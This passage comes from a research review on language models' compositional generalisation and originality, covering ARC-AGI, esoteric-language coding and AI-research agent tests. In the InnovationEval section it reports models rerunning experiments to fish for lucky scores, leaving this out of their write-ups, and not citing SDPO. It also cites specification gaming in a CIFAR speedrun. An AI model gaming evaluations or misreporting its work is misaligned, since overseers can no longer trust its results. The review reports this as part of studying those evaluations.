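This is an upper limit on the loss, so a small Δ can guarantee success, but a large Δ does not imply failure. If the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. That is higher than any possible loss, so the theorem is consistent with any score from zero to perfect.

Two operations are also very few to generalise from. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained small models on strings of six symbols with up to five operations in a row. Each of the five positions had four possible operations, plus the option of doing nothing, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. After training on a small number of these, the models generalised to the rest, and did so better when they wrote out the intermediate results. But when the training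 data always put an operation in the same position, the models failed on some combinations that put it elsewhere. With somewhat more varied training data, the models also generalised to these new orders, of which there are about 4 million.

### When written steps are enough

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, derived conditions under which a model can solve a long problem after training only on its steps. Suppose the problem takes T steps and each step is k tokens long. Let R_i be the model's average loss on step i when everything before that step is correct, and let B be the largest possible loss on a token. Then the average loss R on the final answer satisfies

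R ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

In words, a model that is good enough at each step will also be good at the whole problem, even if it has never seen the steps together. The proof bounds the chance that the first mistake happens at each step. The model always picks the most probable token, so when it picks a wrong one, the right one had a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token was therefore at least log 2, and the average loss over the k tokens of the step was at least (log 2)/k. So a step with a low average loss rarely goes wrong. The result follows from adding up the chances of a first mistake at each step and counting the full loss B whenever there is one.

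The factor multiplying the sum does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum usually grows as steps are added. The limit can also be loose. With 20 tokens per step, the factor is at least 40, so if nine steps each have a loss of 0.001, the limit guarantees at best that the final loss is below about 0.36.

A model also has to learn the steps from a finite number of examples. If it trains on n examples of each step, the full result has the form

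R ≤ (B × k / log 2) × [best achievable sum of step losses + a × √(T/n) + 2 × (d₁ + … + d_T)]

Here a depends on the size of the model and how certain we want to be. The square root comes from using the same network for every step, so examples of one step help with the others. A problem with four times as many steps only doubles this term, while treating each step separately would quadruple it. d_i measures how much the model's loss on step i can differ between the training examples and the actual problem, and is zero if the steps in the problem are drawn from the same distribution as those in training.

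Liang and colleagues tested this with five operations on strings written in a six-symbol alphabet: reversing, substituting, duplicating, removing duplicates and rotating. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on short chains of operations and tested it on chains of up to nine. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Fine-tuning data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
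| Single steps, with written working | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains, with written working | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three-step and five-step chains, with written working | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three-step and five-step chains, answer only | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

The model trained on single steps did worse on long chains than accumulating mistakes would explain. Its 91.8% accuracy on three-step problems corresponds to about 97.2% per step. At that rate it would have solved 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved 22%, so individual steps must have become less reliable in longer chains. A step within a nine-step problem looks different from a step on its own, partly because the list of remaining operations is longer, and the d terms allow for this kind of difference. Training on chains of three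 and five steps removed most of the problem.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues taught one operation only by itself, never in a multi-step example. On nine-step chains, the model was right 87% of the time when the isolated operation was reversing and 67% when it was duplicating. Without written working, it was right 6% of the time for reversing. These results are far better than the 0.01% that Zhao and colleagues found. Pretraining can't be the whole reason for the difference, since Qwen3-14B also scored 0.01% on Zhao and colleagues' task. Liang and colleagues taught all five of their operations separately, so a rule such as "the second operation is always the other one" would not have fitted their training data.

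The written steps also have to contain everything the next step needs. In the standard format, the model recorded the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

### Shortcuts

A chain of thought can also contain too much. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a model to use its intermediate steps. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model can read everything it has written so far. A recursive model starts a fresh context for each subtask, solves it there and passes back only the answer.

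One example is the expression add(square(double(2)), 1), where only last digits count. The recursive model opens a context for square(double(2)), and from there another for double(2). The inner context returns 4, the next one squares it to get 16 and returns 6, and the original context adds 1 to get 7. While the model is working out double(2), its context does not include the rest of the expression.

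Yang and colleagues trained six-layer networks from scratch on such expressions, using the same calculations for both methods. On new problems of lengths seen in training, both models were almost always right. They then tested problems whose full working exceeded the training limit of 595 tokens. At 1 to 1.25 times that limit, the ordinary model scored 79.0% and the recursive model 99.3%. At 1.5 to 2 times, the scores were 14.2% and 99.6%. Guessing one of ten digits would give about 10%. The recursive model fell to 76.4% only beyond five times the limit, where some of the individual subtasks were also longer than in training.

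Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, which are simpler rules that give the right answers on the training data for the wrong reason. For example, suppose a model must recognise strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on all strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits the data perfectly and may be simpler than one that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Training tends to favour simple rules, so a network may learn the list even though it could represent the counting rule.

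To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, and in another, whether the answer's position in the text was odd or even revealed the answer. The recursive model had no access to these clues when it predicted the answer. Both models did well while the clues held. Once the researchers broke the link between clue and answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7% across six such tests, while the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%. The ordinary model's answers matched the planted clue in 70% to 99% of cases, so it had learned the shortcut.

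They also proved that if the ordinary model learns a rule simpler than any rule based on the subtask alone, it must fail on some subtask from its training data when the surrounding text is removed. A recursive model that fits its training data will solve any subtask it has seen, wherever that subtask appears. This guarantee doesn't cover new subtasks, and someone still has to provide training examples that divide the problem sensibly. The experiment also can't show how often similar shortcuts occur in ordinary text, because the researchers planted the clues.

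### New paths through a graph of concepts

The tasks so far each have one correct answer, but research problems often have many. Schapiro and colleagues built a network of 17,576 artificial concepts joined by 52,728 labelled links. A model had to connect two given concepts by a path that used certain labels and avoided others. It learned the links and many example paths during training, but the pairs of concepts in the test were all new. The prompt did not list the links, so the model had to recall them.

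A valid path's score was its usefulness multiplied by its novelty. Usefulness increased with the number of conditions the path met, and novelty increased with the path's length and the rarity of its labels. An invalid path scored zero. Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, and scores rose with model size and training compute. For a fixed number of parameters, there was also a best depth, which was around eight layers for the 100-million-parameter models. Much shallower or deeper models of that size scored worse.

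The smaller models failed mostly by inventing concepts or links. The 100-million-parameter model did this much less often, and paths that broke the rules in other ways became almost as common as inventions. At all three sizes, novelty decreased as the number of conditions increased. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that the same tradeoff could explain why large models propose research ideas that are original but impractical. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest version of Llama 3.1 has about 4,000 times as many parameters as their largest model. They also took only one answer per problem, always choosing the most probable token, so the results don't show what the models could have found with repeated sampling. Every successful path used links from the training data, so the experiment tests new combinations, not new concepts.

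### What carries over to large models

The weakness at combining facts without written steps seems to carry over to models trained with general text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested such models on questions about birth years that required first identifying a second person. Only the models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text preceded the question. The same models answered the one-step version almost perfectly. Today's largest models are bigger, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap narrows with size, though it doesn't matter when a model can write out its steps.

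The small models' failures on withheld combinations are a poorer guide to large models, because the small models trained on so little variety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separated the effects of variety and quantity in image-recognition networks. Training on a wider range of combinations helped the networks handle new ones, but more examples of the same combinations were not enough. A web corpus contains a huge range of combinations, and the repair experiment by Zhao and colleagues showed that even a few examples of a missing combination can be enough for a model to handle it. This should make large models better at composition, but it also makes their successes harder to interpret, because a handful of similar examples somewhere in the corpus might explain them.

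Models of any size may rely on shortcuts, and a model that does can score 100% on every test that resembles its training data. Large corpora may break many shortcuts by showing the same subtask in different contexts, but nobody can check this for each skill. All these models learned from worked examples or correct answers. Search and reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills, but the theory of Liang and colleagues explicitly excludes them.

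## Tests of finished models on deliberately unfamiliar problems

Researchers who test a finished commercial model can't see its training data, so they can't prove that a problem is missing from it and instead pick problems that are very unlikely to be there. Some invent puzzles with new rules. Others set ordinary problems but ask for the answers in a programming language that few people use. A simpler method is to use material that appeared after the model's training ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The release date rules out copies of the game in the training data but not similar material, since the game is a sequel and people have written many guides to the original.

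Once researchers publish a test, its questions and answers can end up in later models' training data, which is called contamination. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a finding that some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, a contamination-free set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K, a similar and widely used set. It also cites a finding that reordering the options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, lowered accuracy by up to 13%, which suggests that some correct answers depended on superficial patterns.

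Testers usually keep the questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a puzzle competition, says the organisers report top scores only on private and semi-private tasks for this reason. But many commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the questions to those servers. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar problems.

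### OMEGA

In *OMEGA* (June 2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model themselves, so they knew exactly which problems its latest training had covered. They wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems and compute the answers. Each of their three axes, based on Boden's types of creativity, tests a different kind of departure from the training problems.

| Axis | Example of a training problem | Example of a test problem |
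|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular polygon with 12 sides |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words one can make from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c |

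The compositional example requires factoring both polynomials, into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), then identifying the common factor, x² + 1. In the transformative example, the method from training goes through the cases one by one, which becomes unworkable for a general n. It is much easier to start from all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

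Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with a checker, using 1,000 problems per experiment. *OMEGA* reports in its summary that, on the exploratory axis, training raised accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points at the difficulty levels it covered and 19 points at higher levels. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% on harder puzzles. But accuracy on the hardest highest-common-factor problems stayed at 3%, even when training included the level just below.

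Gains were smaller on compositional problems, which combine two skills. These typically improved by less than 6 points, even though training raised accuracy on one geometry skill from 13% to 69%. On transformative problems, which call for a different method, the model mostly scored below 20% before training and often 0% afterwards. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy versions that the old method could still solve. On matrix-rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it from 70% to 40% on those that called for another method.

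These results concern what a model learns from a narrow set of examples. They don't show that the missing methods were outside its original training data, since counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a textbook trick. The matrix results suggest that the model already used a suitable method fairly often and that training on the examples made it do so less often.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, but only on problems of increasing complexity. All four scored near 100% on the simplest problems and fell towards zero as complexity rose. In about 38% of its wrong responses, DeepSeek-R1 had found the right answer and then abandoned it. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these scores are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026.

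### Ordinary programs in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra separated how hard a problem is from how unfamiliar the programming language is. Their benchmark, first released in March 2026, has 80 programming problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra then asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, invented mostly as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents by one. A Befunge-98 program is a grid the computer can read in four directions, a Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program is written as a play.

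The models received the language's documentation with each problem. GPT-5.4 got the highest score in any esoteric language, 11.2% in Befunge-98, when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the errors. The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Giving them three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 points. Repeated sampling also helped little. GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% with one sample to 8.8% with eight.

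These languages are hard by design as well as rare, so rarity can't fully explain the scores. Brainfuck has no named variables or functions, and most human programmers would struggle to write a long program in it without running it. The scores also don't rise with the amount of public code. GitHub lists 2,028 projects tagged with Brainfuck, 125 with Whitespace and 86 with Befunge-98, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace.

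By June, the gap had almost disappeared for the same model. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models work as agents that could edit files and run programs without limit. Each agent could submit up to three solutions per problem to hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting. This follow-up left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow.

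| Language | Up to five revisions with feedback | Agent with files and an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code, a method called metaprogramming, instead of writing it by hand. When Claude Opus 4.6 tried to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck and passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse pieces of code, while writing Brainfuck directly requires tracking every position.

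Sharma and colleagues then banned the models from writing programs in other languages to generate the Brainfuck code. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. Since GPT-5.4 had solved only five with limited feedback, the freedom to run and edit code probably explains part of the improvement, and translating the task into a familiar language explains most of the rest. Writing a generator is composition, and the idea is not new, since people have written programs that generate Brainfuck before.

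Weaker models could not use the idea just from reading about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems when given a written description, but it solved 64 when given a small library of Python helper functions that contained no solved problems. With the same library, the smaller Haiku 4.5 improved only from four to seven, so the tools helped only models that could already build something with them.

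### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of tests in 2019 to measure how well a system learns new rules. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. The best commercial model scored 37.6% that December, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

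In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the puzzles with small games. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided numbers, letters and resemblance to existing games. To check that the games differed from one another, they tested whether one program could solve two of them with less than half the code of two separate solutions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers, so acting at random earns very little.

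Human testers could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. The following scores come from ARC Prize, except the July result with retained memory, which comes from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup with retained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
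| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra was also learning the games with less trial and error than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with retained memory, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### What the two setups measure

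The setups differ mainly in how much the model can remember. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it became too long. On the public games, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

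Neither setup gives the model any information about a specific game. The higher scores therefore show that the trained model can work out unfamiliar rules, but it needs software that preserves its conclusions over a long series of moves. The standard setup also requires the model to decide what to write in its notes. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with that setup, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, and at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with retained memory. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes, and now reports both scores. Retained memory seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

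A setup can also contain much of the solution. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used software that people had written for ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 97.1% on a game those people knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the strategy for the known game must have come largely from them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) instead describes a system with general-purpose tools, built on an open model. The system tests guesses about a game and saves confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, though some versions had gone through reinforcement learning beforehand.

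### Wider generalisation or wider training data

Rising scores could mean that models handle unfamiliar problems better, or that developers have trained them on so many similar problems that the test is no longer unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the second happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC-AGI tests. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, then check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a secret test puzzle may closely resemble one from training even if nobody leaked it.

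The paper's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in the model's training data, but it does not show how many points they added to its score.

The later games better show how far the skill extends. In July 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Even with retained memory, it scored only 38.3% on the public games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Memory may explain some of these differences, but skill at the grid puzzles did not guarantee skill at the games.

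By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on the games. Their developers had known the format since March and could have trained the models on similar games they made themselves. A Hacker News comment quotes Chollet as saying he expected a model to saturate the test in about a year, depending on how far developers targeted it, but the best models took about six months. Targeted training would not give a model the rules of a private game, which it still has to discover by playing. The scores could reflect both targeted training and a general ability to learn games, because practice on many invented games may teach a general method for learning new ones, just as training on varied combinations helped the small networks handle new combinations.

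GPT-5.4's score on esoteric programming languages rose from at most 11.2% to almost 100% when it was given tools. More training can't explain the improvement, because the model was the same. It is also unlikely to have learned from published solutions, since OpenAI released it in the same month as the benchmark. In this case, the test without tools underestimated what the model could do.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can learn new rules in small, closed games at least as efficiently as people. They are weaker evidence of ability on problems without a fixed goal. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and much simpler than the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. A new kind of test would help to answer this if researchers let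 the models keep their memory and recorded the first scores before developers could train for the test.

### Originality in writing

A story or poem has no correct answer, so researchers who test writing for novelty have to judge its quality as well. Random letters would be highly original, and a copied masterpiece would be very good. Padmakumar and colleagues, whose counts of new word sequences showed how little of a model's output is copied at length, combined both qualities in one score. If o is the share of word sequences that do not appear in the training data and q is a rating of quality, both between 0 and 1, the score is their harmonic mean:

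novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

A text with o = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 0.18, while a text with 0.5 for each scores 0.5, although both have the same ordinary average. Unusual wording therefore cannot make up for poor quality.

In 2025, Padmakumar and colleagues applied this score to story endings, poems and unusual uses for tools generated by the open model families OLMo and Pythia. Text from the base models was less novel than text by people. Raising the temperature made the text more original but lowered its quality, whereas larger models and further training after pretraining improved the balance between the two.

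Outside researchers cannot calculate the score for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra because doing so requires searching the training data. The 2025 results therefore come from much weaker models than those that solved the ARC-AGI games.

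## Asking models to reinvent a discovery they have not seen

Some researchers test models on real discoveries instead of invented puzzles and games. They choose a result that people found after the model's training data ended, give the model roughly what was known beforehand, and compare its answer with the human one. The researchers therefore know that a solution exists and how good it can be, which they would not know for an open problem.

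The cutoff date keeps the published result out of the training data, but not the ideas that led to it. Asking a model to improve a particular step of a method can also reveal that an improvement is possible there, which the original discoverers had to guess.

### A hidden training method

The research group Epoch AI built a test of this kind called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises its first results. The discovery hidden from the models was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a language-model training method published in January 2026.

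*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to address a weakness of reinforcement learning with a checker. A model may write a program of a thousand tokens and get back a single number, which doesn't show which tokens caused the failure. But many checkers also produce text, such as an error message. SDPO adds this text to the model's input and has the model recompute the probability of each token in its failed attempt. The tokens that caused the error should now get a lower probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the text towards its probabilities with it, so the model acts as its own teacher and gets feedback on every token. Distillation and reinforcement learning with a checker were both already well known, so SDPO is mainly a new combination of known parts.

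Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Each had a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours on the processors that train neural networks. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither could use the internet.

Only Sol made a measurable improvement. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye say Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, and Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, puts its gain at 2% of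 SDPO's.

Both models claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Both models' transcripts show that they had identified this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. Owen and Bye add that both write-ups gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

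Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These scores are weak evidence of whether models can invent, because the models seem to have remembered SDPO.

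No model matched SDPO's published result, even when it had memorised the paper or Epoch AI had supplied it. Sol's 15% therefore reflects difficulty in carrying out an idea as well as in finding one. If, hypothetically, a model given the paper could reach only 60%, then 60% would be the right comparison for a model working without it.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Much research doesn't produce a score that is easy to compare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and each paper's authors graded what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

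One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has shifted away from what the model was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and full web access.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first one 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, the median prediction among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better.

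Engineering was not the obstacle, since the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents also had enough initial ideas. The researchers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

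The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, based mostly on results from small or artificial datasets, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had days left but did not try a fundamentally different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

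The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A program that could reliably recognise good research could check agents' work during reinforcement learning, which might improve them quickly. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that this reviewer was given only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

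They repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset with a shift in it, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost none of it going to develop its best candidate.

Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to inflate results. Their agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The tasks may explain the difference, because Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score, while those in this study were writing a paper.

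Several things limit what the two rejections show. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had already answered the questions in their own way, after months of research and with far more GPU time than the agents had. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they released the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

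Their paper also mentions that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit applied in Epoch AI's test, the 2% could understate what the underlying model can do.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had already seen similar problems when they tried four times to produce machine-learning papers with a team of six language-model agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. One of these problems was that the agents repeatedly favoured defaults from their training data, which is more direct evidence of dependence on that data than a low score is.

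### Fast and slow feedback

Fable 5 did much better on a task with quick, clear feedback. In the CIFAR speedrun, competitors train a network to classify small images with 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one processor. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the record time by 7.6%, although some of its entries exploited loopholes and people had to regrade them.

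A speedrun takes seconds, so an agent can try a thousand changes in a few hours. Training a language model takes much longer. If each run used eight processors for twelve hours, Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hours would cover only 31 runs. With 31 noisy results, an agent has to choose its experiments carefully and can't rely on trial and error as it could with thousands. Feedback was also exact in many of the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, because a computer could check the proofs.

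More computing power can partly make up for slow feedback. Import AI (2026) reports that the startup Intology's system, given huge amounts of compute, beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can improve small language models after pretraining. But a larger budget helps only if the agent uses it, and the agents running on Opus 4.8 left much of their budget unused.

The newest models still have trouble with tasks of this kind. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. A model's score is the share of the gap between the two that it closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the model's version solves 74%, the score is (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more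 than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. These percentages are not comparable with Epoch AI's 15%, which was a share of what a human method had achieved. In RSI Bench, 100% is a perfect score, which human researchers might not reach either.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Other studies separate having an idea from carrying it out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language processing researchers. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated these alongside a language model's proposals without knowing which were which. The raters judged the model's ideas more novel (an average of 5.64 out of 10, against 4.84 for the experts' ideas) but slightly less feasible. Of 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

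A proposal can sound original because nobody has found out why it doesn't work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang therefore had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from either a model or human experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

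In the follow-up, unlike in the agent studies, people with similar skills carried out both sets of ideas, so the model's weaker results can't be due to bad programming by an agent. But the model's ideas came from a 2024 system, and the same gap may not exist for the models of late 2026.

Language-model judges would make such studies cheaper, but their verdicts on novelty are unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts on the same idea. Human judgement is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

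### Models that have read only old text

Every test so far used a modest discovery from the past year or so. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. A model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915.

Many of the parts of general relativity were in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, two years later, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces and the calculus it requires. No text contained the claim that matter curves space and time, or the equations for how much. General relativity is therefore a new combination of existing parts if the parts are mathematical tools, but if they are physical theories, it also needs a concept that was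 missing.

A model could also check a candidate theory against Mercury's orbit without any information from after 1911. Astronomers already knew that the orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives the right amount.

Researchers have built models with historical cutoffs, but only small ones. A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, on about 80 billion tokens of old text. The models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and the group built them mainly for studying the past. Llama 3.1 has about a hundred times as many parameters and was trained on almost 200 times as much text. If a model the size of Ranke-4B failed to derive general relativity, we would not know whether the theory couldn't be derived from its data or the model was too small.

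A success could overstate the model's ability, because later knowledge can leak in. A library may list a book under its original date even though the scanned edition has a modern introduction or footnotes. Developers may also teach the model to answer questions using examples written by a present-day model. Even the person asking can leak the answer by steering the model towards curved space. A single page from a later textbook could contain the field equations, so the developers would have to search the corpus for those equations before crediting the model with a discovery.

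### Few cases and no human controls

Epoch AI tested one discovery, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions. As with repeated samples, two independent failures rule out only success rates above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take about 30 failures. The logs add evidence beyond this count, because they show how the agents failed and that a second model failed in much the same way.

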